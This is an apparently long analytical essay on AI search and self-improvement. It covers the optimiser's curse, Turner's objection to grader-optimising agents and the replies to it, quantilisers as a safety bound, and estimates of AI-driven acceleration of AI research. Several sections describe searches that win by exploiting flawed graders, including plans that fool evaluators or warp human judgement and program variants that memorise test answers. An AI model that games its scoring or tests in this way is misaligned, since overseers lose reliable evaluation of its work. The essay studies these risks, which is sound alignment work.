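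The more important objection is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly over time, by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year on Epoch's estimate. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which uses a larger set of prices, also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, but that the price of any fixed level of performance fell very quickly. Epoch adds that these falls may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to look better on them than they are.

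Greater use of compute doesn't always mean more search per task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise. Suppose an AI spends $1 on a job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and its successor spends $50 on a job that would cost $5,000. The successor uses 50 times as much compute, but both AIs cost 1% as much as the person. The successor uses more because its job is bigger, just as a person takes longer to write a whole program than to fix one line. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. A commenter proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of running models has doubled faster than the length of task they can complete.

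Ord presents strong evidence that long reasoning was essential to the first reasoning models' best scores, but it covers only one pair of models from one company, which is too narrow to support a general claim about recent AI gains. Epoch's figures show that a task that needs a great deal of run-time compute this year may need much less next year. They don't show that run-time compute has stopped mattering at the frontier, where the newest results are often still expensive.

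### Distillation moves search into the weights

Distillation is one reason for that fall, since a network can learn to give directly the answers that a long search found. AlphaGo Zero learned in this way continuously. At every move of its training games it searched, and gradient descent then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the probabilities π that the search produced, and the third penalises large weights. The improved network then guided a better search, which supplied better targets for the next round. After 29 million games, the network was drawing on the results of an enormous number of earlier searches, even when it played without search. Silver and colleagues' rating of 3,055 therefore measures its play without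 *new* search.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on the results of 8,864 days of computation by a different program, Stockfish, which does search. The network needs only one evaluation per legal move, so this is amortised optimisation on a large scale. But its tournament rating was still 412 points below that of the Stockfish set-up that produced its training data. Larger networks narrowed the gap without closing it, and Ruoss and colleagues suggested that a different design or better training might be necessary.

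Search continues to help even as distillation improves the weights. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy network alone, without scoring each legal move separately. But the strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, both with search. Those ratings aren't comparable with the earlier ones, so we can't use them to tell whether the contribution of search has grown or shrunk. Better weights let a system reach a given result with less computation, and they also give the next search a better starting point.

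In language models, the fall from 43 million tokens to 5 million on FrontierMath may be partly due to the same process, although larger models and training for shorter reasoning could also explain it. The Erdős problems will provide a more direct example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of results, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. No model that Epoch had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff late enough to include any of these solutions. Astra spent between 5 and 19 hours finding the disproof of problem 74, but a later model may learn it in training and write it out with almost no search.

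## Whether a capable AI would choose to run large searches

A model that learned a proof in training doesn't need to search for it again. The reasons for expecting more capable AI systems to run large searches therefore concern problems that training hasn't already solved. They form a short argument:

1. Hard new problems reward comparing many candidates.
2. A capable agent will know this and have the compute to act on it.
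3. It can trust its own scoring of what it finds.
4. So it will run large searches.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, but the first two also hold less generally than they seem to.

### What extra candidates are worth

Comparing candidates helps only if some of them are good. Epoch AI's 172 attempts at 56 Erdős problems produced no solutions.

A better source of candidates can also replace a lot of searching. Suppose the candidates' values follow a normal distribution. With perfect scoring, the best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.86 above it. An agent whose typical candidate is 1.6 standard deviations better would therefore get about the same result from 1,000 candidates as the original agent gets from a million. The first premise holds best where good candidates are rare but within reach, or where each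 round of candidates can build on the last, as in evolutionary program search.

The second premise requires knowledge and compute. Knowledge is the easier requirement to meet. When GPT-6 Astra could run code in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, it wrote its own maze solver. Compute costs money, and doubling a search improves the result less than one might expect. Going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 raises the best candidate's score by only about 0.2 standard deviations. That gain might be worth paying for in a program that a thousand warehouses will run every night, but not in one that a single warehouse will run once.

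The premise also leaves out the condition that the agent must want the best result it can get. If the engineer only needs the stock program to finish before the morning shift, an AI that shares her aim can stop at the first variant that finishes in time. Knowing that more search would find a faster program gives it no reason to continue.

### The optimiser's curse

The third premise runs into trouble even when every score is honest. Suppose the AI is choosing among 1,000 ways to reorganise the warehouse and can only estimate how good each one is. The true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in its estimates follow the same distribution, independently of the values, and

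score = value + error

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given score, and the winning plan's true value averages about 2.3.

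This is the optimiser's curse, in which the candidate with the best estimated score tends to be overestimated. In this example it causes disappointment but no harm, because a plan worth 2.3 is still much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. Searching a million plans would do better still, as the winner would score 6.9 and be worth 3.4.

The decision analysts who named the curse proposed marking down each score according to how uncertain it is. In the example, the agent would halve every score, which gives it accurate expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, while an exotic plan scores 3 with a typical error of 2. The general rule is to divide each score by 1 plus the variance of its error, which gives the familiar plan 2/1.25 = 1.6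 and the exotic one 3/5 = 0.6, so the familiar plan wins. But this works only if the agent has correct figures for how widely the values and errors vary, and a very wide search tends to find the plans for which those figures are wrong.

Everything changes if very large errors are more common than the bell curve allows, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so that one error in 100 is bigger than 10 and one in 10,000 is bigger than 100. (These errors average 2 instead of 0, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the ranking.) For a high score s, the average true value is now

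normal errors: s/2

heavy-tailed errors: about 3/s

With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score indicates a *worse* plan once scores are high enough. A score of 40 could come from a value of 2 and an error of 38, or a value of 0 and an error of 40. The two errors are almost equally likely, but a value of 2 is only about one-seventh as likely as a value of 0. A very high score therefore mainly indicates a large error.

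The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan under different ways of choosing:

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the top tenth by score | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| At random from the top hundredth by score | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Highest score of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| Highest score of a million | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With normal errors, harder selection always pays. With heavy-tailed errors, mild selection helps and hard selection loses almost all of the gain.

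The result depends on whether the values or the errors have the heavier tail. If the values had the heavy tail and the errors were normal, the result would reverse, and nearly all of a very high score would be real. That may be the case in research, if a few ideas are worth far more than all the rest. In practice, though, errors are not always independent of value. A stock program that silently drops the most difficult orders runs faster as a result, so a careless test would give its best score to a program that is worse than having none.

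### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known objection to the third premise in a 2022 essay written with Garrett Baker. He considers an AI built to produce diamonds, with one part that proposes plans and another that grades them by how many diamonds they should yield. If the first part aims only for a high grade, any plan that fools the grader serves that aim at least as well as a plan that makes diamonds, and usually better, because the number of diamonds a plan can really produce is limited.

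A large enough search will find a plan that gets a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grader. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from. Suppose simulated people grade each plan by thinking for 5,000 years about how many diamonds it would produce. People's minds aren't secure against every possible input, so at least one plan will impair their judgement and make them report an enormous number. Turner argues that a simpler grader has the same weakness. A formula that counts diamonds in a predicted future will have mistakes in its definition of a diamond or in the predictions, and the search will favour the plans whose grades those mistakes inflate most.

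He thinks a superintelligent search over real-world plans would exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving one strawberry just as it would exploit a grader for human values, so he doesn't blame the complexity of the goal. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against something as intelligent as the part proposing the plans, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than that part.

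Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. As he gets smarter, he discovers a plan to chalk strange symbols on an unused blackboard and tilt his head at a certain angle. According to his model of his mother, she would rate this plan 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The other child cares about working hard, so he never looks for such a plan, and it wouldn't interest him because it involves no work.

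In a follow-up essay, Turner describes how the second child might plan. Before class, the boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in mathematics, traces the distraction to its cause, and leaves to ask another boy about the homework. He finds something to change and changes it, without ranking a long list of possible mornings. Turner thinks adults plan similarly. He estimates that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the optimisation happens in the habits of thought that produced those three.

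An agent can predict the results of using a particular method to choose plans, as well as the results of a particular plan. If the method is to generate every possible plan and take the highest-scoring one, a capable agent should predict that the winner will exploit a flaw in the agent's scoring. It would then reject the method because it serves the agent's goals badly. It would also save the effort of protecting its judgement against its own search. On this view, greater intelligence gives an agent a reason to avoid the largest searches and rely on good habits for generating plans.

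Turner doesn't object to using grades in training, where they shape an agent that may end up caring about something else. He also doesn't object to planning, or to picking the most enjoyable of five ideas for an afternoon. He accepts that the curse comes in degrees. Someone choosing among three research projects may pass over the best one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to die as a result. His objection is therefore very strong against a search through 10¹⁰⁰ plans, but whether 10,000 is too many depends on how often and how badly the scoring fails.

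### Replies to the objection

One commenter answered that people will build systems that plan because planning is useful, whether the systems generate a few plans and pick the best or search a tree of possibilities, and that no known method can safely replace it. The commenter thought that telling people not to build such systems would be enough only if planning turned out to be ineffective, or if everyone could be persuaded and networks didn't learn to plan by themselves. Otherwise, researchers have to find a way to keep the benefits of planning without its dangers. Turner replied that he objected only to designs in which the agent aims for a high evaluation, not to planning itself.

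It is an open question whether anyone can build a strong system without that feature. A commenter in the discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be …* could think of no realistic design for a strong reinforcement-learning agent that wouldn't search for inputs that fool its value function, the part that estimates how good a situation is, and said such a design would be an important advance. One commenter's failure to think of a design is weak evidence that none exists, but it does show that Turner's alternative described a mind without yet explaining how to build one.

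The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that if one developer's AI searches for the highest-scoring plan and another's doesn't, the second will lose in a fair competition. Turner thought the opposite, because the first AI wastes computing power on fooling itself. Wei Dai replied that an agent which rules out most plans still has to choose among the rest, and can still come across a bad plan that looks good. People, for example, consider few plans but still join cults and adopt ruinous ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole human society might have to search as much as the society does.

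The total number of plans considered matters even when each person searches very little. Suppose a million people each consider three plans a day, or about 1.1 billion a year between them. If one plan in 100 million is both disastrous and irresistible, they will come across about 11 such plans a year. An AI that did all their thinking would face the same number unless its judgement were better than theirs. Turner replied that most such disasters involve other people who craft ideas to win followers, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are. Wei Dai thought that many of these ideas came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions.

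This reply seriously weakens the idea that good habits make large searches unnecessary. It shows that a capable system may do an enormous amount of searching in total through many small searches, but not that it would ever compare a billion plans and choose the top one. Many small choices among three good candidates are less exposed to the curse than one choice among a billion.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this picture of human thought. In his view, choosing plans by how well they score is "more-or-less how human brains choose plans", and nobody could feasibly build a generally intelligent AI that does otherwise. He thought Turner's real target was a simple grader, meaning one that never changes, ignores warning signs such as a plan seeming sketchy, and faces a huge range of unfamiliar plans. A grader made of a billion remembered patterns might be much harder to fool.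 He also argued that giving the AI a direct desire for diamonds would not remove the problem, because the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's, and what the AI regards as a brilliant new way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like an exploited loophole.

After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that an agent is a "grader-optimiser" only if a high grade is its main or only aim, so someone who uses a grade as a rough guide to something else isn't one. This definition makes the two positions compatible on how people think, but Byrnes's point about the programmer still holds.

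Another exchange was about whether the reflective agent has a reason to limit its search. A commenter observed that an agent can regard its scoring as mistaken only if it cares about something besides the score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible course of action by its expected reward, cares about nothing else. It would count fooling the source of the reward as a success, so it would gain nothing by searching less. A defender of Turner's argument conceded this. The commenter also thought that an agent that directly wants diamonds could develop the same problem. If it ran fleets of factories, a saving of 0.001% would be worth a lot, so it would keep examining processes that add slightly more impurity and asking whether the product still counts as diamond.

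Whether a capable AI would restrain its searches therefore depends on whether it wants high scores for their own sake or uses them to estimate something else it cares about. If it uses them as estimates, the optimiser's curse gives it a reason to hold back where those estimates are poor. The argument from reflection gives no such reason to an AI whose goal is the high score itself.

### Quantilisers

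An agent can also select without taking the top candidate. One commenter imagined getting GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling from the model would mostly give sensible essays, but the commenter expected a search for the highest-scoring text to find something like the word "good" repeated 600 times. Ordinary samples stay close to the kind of text on which the model's probabilities are reliable, while a search for the highest score moves away from such text.

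Another commenter put the difference in mathematical terms. Let P be the distribution of plans that the agent would normally come up with, and choose a new distribution π that maximises

average score under π − KL(π‖P)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers also use to measure distance for best-of-n sampling. It penalises departures from normal plans. The solution makes each plan's probability proportional to P(plan) × e^score, so good plans become more likely but ordinary ones remain possible. This gives no firm guarantee, because if an error can raise a score without limit, e^score can outweigh even a tiny P(plan).

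Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, proposed a rule in 2016 that does give a guarantee. Her *quantiliser* works like this:

1. Start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what careful human engineers would do.
2. Rank the actions by their scores.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction q, measured by probability under the trusted distribution.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

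Because the agent spreads its choice over a fraction q of the original probability, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Averaging over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

If q is 0.01 and a careful engineer would cause a particular disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes it at most once in 10,000 decisions. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or how the scoring might fail, and even if the grader gives its highest score to the worst actions.

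Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee when n is small. The chance that any of 100 trusted draws is disastrous is at most 100 in a million, which is again one in 10,000. At a million draws, this upper limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a quantiliser obtains an average value of 0.2 with q = 0.01 and 0.7 with q = 0.1, compared with 0.08 for the best of 1,000. With normal errors, the gentler rules sacrifice some value for safety that the agent turns out not to need.

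The safety of this approach depends on the trusted distribution. Turner asked where it would come from, and whether the top fraction of it would contain many plans that actually make diamonds. A uniform distribution over all possible plans isn't safe, since most of the plans that pass a high threshold might do so by fooling the grader. Human behaviour is a better starting point, but a model that imitates people only approximates it, and such a model is hardest to check on one-in-a-million events. The risk also accumulates over many decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

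The guarantee makes a quantiliser less competitive, because it limits breakthroughs as much as disasters. If a careful engineer would think of a brilliant design once in a million attempts, the quantiliser will produce it at most once in 10,000. A rival that draws a million candidates from the same distribution has a 63% chance of finding the design, and will use it if its grader can recognise it. A developer under commercial pressure could lower q to catch up, but this would weaken the guarantee proportionally.

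Repeating the process still trades safety for capability. Suppose the developer trains a new model to imitate the quantiliser's choices, treats that model as the trusted distribution, and applies the rule again with q = 0.01. The second system can find designs that the first would almost never have produced. But each round multiplies the possible increase in harm by 100, so after two rounds the one-in-a-million disaster could happen once in 100 decisions. A commenter on Turner's essay accurately described quantilisation as a dial that trades capability for safety. Quantilisation is still useful when a task needs only modest selection, as much ordinary work does.

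### Where checking is cheap and reliable

Both the curse and Turner's objection are much weaker if the scores are nearly always right. Turner allows for one trivial case, a grader that gives full marks to a single plan written in advance and zero to everything else. No other plan can fool this grader, but it can't help us find a new one. He claims we don't know how to make a search over real-world plans choose one that does what we wanted and that we couldn't have specified ourselves.

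Mathematical proofs come close to meeting both conditions within a narrower domain. The proof checker Lean can check proofs that nobody could have written in advance, so an agent can try a million of them without becoming much more likely to accept a wrong one. The checker could have a bug, which a large search would be likely to find, but independent checkers make this easier to catch. A more ordinary risk is that someone mistranslates the problem into Lean, in which case the search may find a valid proof of a different, easier statement.

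Timed programs are nearly as good, but timing them involves two kinds of error. The first is noise. If the AI times ten thousand variants once each, the one with the fastest time was probably lucky as well as quick. Timing the best 20 again removes most of this error with little extra compute, because the luck in the first run doesn't carry over to the next. The second kind of error is a flaw in the tests. A variant might store the correct matches for the test orders and print them. It would win every repeat of the same test, so detecting it requires new orders.

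The same distinction applies to using several graders. Averaging four independent scores halves the typical error, which in the example with normal errors raises the true value of the best of 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. But graders trained on the same material may make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

A search can also do well with a fallible grader, as it does in board games. AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who was winning was often wrong, yet search made the program much stronger. The rules of Go are exact, so the program could follow a promising move several turns further and see whether the estimate held up. An AI can't check a plan for running a company this way, because the results may take years to arrive and the company can carry out only one plan.

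The first three premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the fourth. If a capable agent cares about the result and not the score, it has good reason to run large searches where it can check candidates easily and reliably, and much less reason elsewhere. It might consider three overall plans for the warehouse, then test ten thousand versions of one program within the plan it chooses. Current practice fits this pattern, since AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator before it can start.

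An agent can widen the range of problems open to large searches by building its own checks. It can write more tests, translate an argument into Lean, or simulate a warehouse and try ten thousand layouts in an afternoon. These checks make search more attractive, but a search can exploit errors in a simulation, as it can with any other grader. If the simulation leaves out the time that forklifts spend waiting for each other, the winning layout will probably send them all down the same aisle.

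## When the search is for a better AI system

A better AI system, unlike a better warehouse layout, can carry out the next search itself and may find an even better system. Whether this loop leads to Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one, and on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

### Crossover and growth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two quantities. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves, he proposed, equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to improvement). Suppose people outside the system supply a constant effort E, and the system adds c for every unit of its own intelligence I. With R for recalcitrance, the rate of improvement is

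dI/dt = (E + cI)/R

Crossover comes when the system's effort equals everyone else's, so that cI = E, or I = E/c.

What happens next depends on R. Let E be 10 and c be 1, which puts crossover at I = 10, and let R also be 10 at that moment. The system is then improving by 2 units a month. The table follows I from there under three assumptions about R:

| Months after crossover | R stays constant | R rises in proportion to I | R is proportional to 1/I |
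|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 23 | 19 | 47 |
| 10 | 44 | 26 | infinite since month 6.9 |
| 20 | 138 | 39 | |

A constant R gives exponential growth. If R rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty cancels out the system's extra effort, and growth is roughly linear, slowing from 2 units a month at crossover towards 1. After 20 months this system does about 80% of the work of improving itself but improves more slowly than it did at crossover, so crossover alone doesn't imply an explosion.

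Bostrom expected machines to be easier to improve than brains, partly because people can add hardware to a computer. But developers make easy improvements like this as soon as they can, so a system that reached human level would already have had many of them. Outside effort, E, may also grow, because a promising project attracts money and staff. Doubling E speeds up progress, but it also doubles the level of intelligence at which crossover comes.

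The formula has no unit for intelligence, and the shape of the growth depends on the unit. A score that rises by one point a month is growing linearly, but if capability is defined as 2 to the power of that score, the same system's capability doubles every month. A claim about exponential growth needs a measure with a practical meaning, such as the amount of compute required to reach a given level of performance.

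### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by putting its gains back into improving itself. He illustrated this with the number k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to k more of the same size, the first one eventually produces

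1 + k + k² + k³ + …

improvements in total. That is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, but there is no limit if k is 1 or more.

His case for k below 1 is that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal gain. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains only the natural logarithm of that number, it gets 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. His case for k slightly above 1 is that the world economy, where people reinvest their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. His case for a much larger k is that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms.

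Speed depends on delays as well as on k. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles a reactor. A developer can install better software at once but has to wait years for a new chip factory. Exponential growth can also be slow. Yudkowsky notes that productivity in rich countries grew exponentially for much of the twentieth century, at about 0.75% a year.

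Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson the objection that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of all progress in computer science, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this summary. In Bostrom's formula, E would then include the work of every other company, university and AI system, so one system's crossover would be very far away. Progress could still become extremely fast for the world as a whole, and Hanson once predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double.

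Yudkowsky argues that whether one AI project pulls away from the others depends on how easily improvements spread. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, got none of the genetic changes that improved human ancestors' brains, and fell further behind. One AI project is more likely to pull away if there are few projects, they keep their methods secret and their systems are too different for improvements to carry over. Distillation makes the last condition less likely to hold, since a rival can train on a stronger model's outputs. But with high enough returns, a lead of a few days could be decisive even if improvements normally spread well.

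Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that R would rise too steeply for an explosion. He treated prediction as an essential part of intelligence and asked how a system could get better at it. An ideal predictor starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it on data. It can calculate the update more accurately until the calculation is perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its priors by reasoning, because they are by definition what it believes before learning anything. That leaves better data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concluded that changes to algorithms alone wouldn't produce an explosion, though he didn't consider his argument decisive.

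The ceilings exist, but Benthall doesn't show how close AI systems are to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. People made most of those advances, using more and more compute for their experiments, but there was clearly a lot of room for improvement. AI systems can also sometimes produce their own data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Benthall's point is stronger for subjects like medicine, where nobody knows the exact rules and every test takes time.

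### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky also cites evolution as evidence of high returns. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve. He admits this argument is heavily oversimplified.

Other writers have used evolution to ask whether a system's own learning can take it further than the process that created it. In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet the minds it produced went on to master physics and reach the Moon with hardly any further genetic change. Soares expected an AI to make a similar leap at some point, becoming competent far beyond anything in its training. He also expected any good aims it had gained from training to carry over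 less well than its abilities.

Steven Byrnes questioned this kind of comparison in 2021. In his view, genes correspond to the code of a learning algorithm, and a lifetime's learning corresponds to training. Human programmers write the code, so he didn't expect an automatic search resembling evolution to do most of the design work. But he expected the learning algorithm, once running, to acquire most of the system's knowledge, as a brain does.

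Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. Natural selection adjusts genes only once a generation, while a person who learned one thing every second would learn nearly 800 million things in 25 years. For most of prehistory, almost all of that learning was lost when the person died, so abilities grew rapidly once language and culture let people pass it on. AI developers don't lose learning in this way, because what a model learns in training stays in its weights. Pope accepted that AI progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems contributed to AI research or looked for their own training data.

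I think Pope is right that the human leap depended on an unusual waste of learning. But his reply applies best to what models learn in training. What a model works out at run time is more like the knowledge that died with its owner, since Astra's weights would be the same after many hours on an Erdős problem. Developers recover some of this knowledge through distillation, or by letting a system keep its notes. Keeping notes made a large difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. Developers are making these gains step by step, so the comparison with humans gives more reason to expect a series of improvements than a single leap.

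### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require the AI to identify a problem, decide what work it needs, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

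These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own staff have, which might let them check such claims.

A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. Suppose people carry out 100 tasks, and Claude adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26% of the tasks but has replaced no human work. Or suppose Claude takes over 26% of the existing work and finishes it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 74% of the original time, which makes it only 1.35 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions in connection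 with Anthropic's code-review bottleneck. The same limit applies to Claude's large speedups of model-training code.

Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is well below the fourfold productivity gain that its staff had reported in a survey earlier in the year. METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It noted that well-calibrated answers to surveys like this are hard to get, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

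Finding good problems is probably the hardest part of AL5. Du and Chung (2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave AI agents the main question and experimental set-up from each of three recent machine-learning papers, but not the findings. Six agents worked in an environment called Station, where they chose their own directions, ran experiments and read one another's results. A seventh agent made them stick to their proposals for a minimum period, and they were regularly prompted to reconsider whether the work mattered. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items beforehand, and the Station agents recovered 62.7% of them on average. OpenAI's Codex, in a version where one agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4%. The research system AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on its language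 model.

One of the three papers was the study of the Sokoban network by Bush, Chung and colleagues, which shares an author with the Station study. The agents recovered 75.8% of its findings but didn't discover that the network plans in both directions. Some of the language models may have seen this paper in training, which turning off web access wouldn't prevent. But the other systems used the same or closely related models and recovered at most 19.2% on this task, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the result. Station's organisation clearly helped, since recovery on this task fell to 57.9% without the supervising agent and the prompts.

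The agents did worse when they had more freedom. They searched well once they had a good question, but were poor at judging which questions were worth asking. On a paper about how networks store information over time, they recovered only 41.9% of the findings. They often tried to improve the network's memory, which they could measure with a score, instead of explaining how it worked. One of the Sokoban paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

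The models did produce some results that weren't in any paper available to them. In a separate test, they studied how one language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through strings of numbers unrelated to the trait. Some of their findings matched a paper that came out after their training data ended. Du and Chung believe another was new: when the trait failed to transfer, retraining only the early layers restored it. People had supplied the topic and suggested general directions, so this is evidence that AI can contribute discoveries to AI research, but not that it can run a whole research programme.

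### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without more human researchers or more training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, which avoids the problem of choosing a unit for intelligence. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity measures each link, as the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

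(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They estimate the terms as follows:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1.
2. Capability rises by about 6.5% for each 1% rise in efficiency. This figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results, on a scale where one extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7.
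3. The response of research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In practice, one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9% to their productivity, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Meeting the threshold would have required around a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't accelerating by itself yet, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

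Other reasonable figures lead to different results. The threefold yearly efficiency gain is an estimate for the first stage of training, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold estimate for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure would raise the return to research to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below their 9%. However, they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity had gone from two to four times the original level over the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19%.

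They also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort from spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of better AI relative to more copies of the existing AI. Data from 2023 put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, reaching the threshold would require spending about half of the research budget on running AI, and at 0.15 even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The real share is unknown. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1% or less.

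In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, since plausible changes to the inputs move the estimate to either side of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code and solving mathematical problems. An AI also has the best reasons to run large searches in these areas. It might become much better at making algorithms efficient while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to judge.

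### Compute as a shared limit

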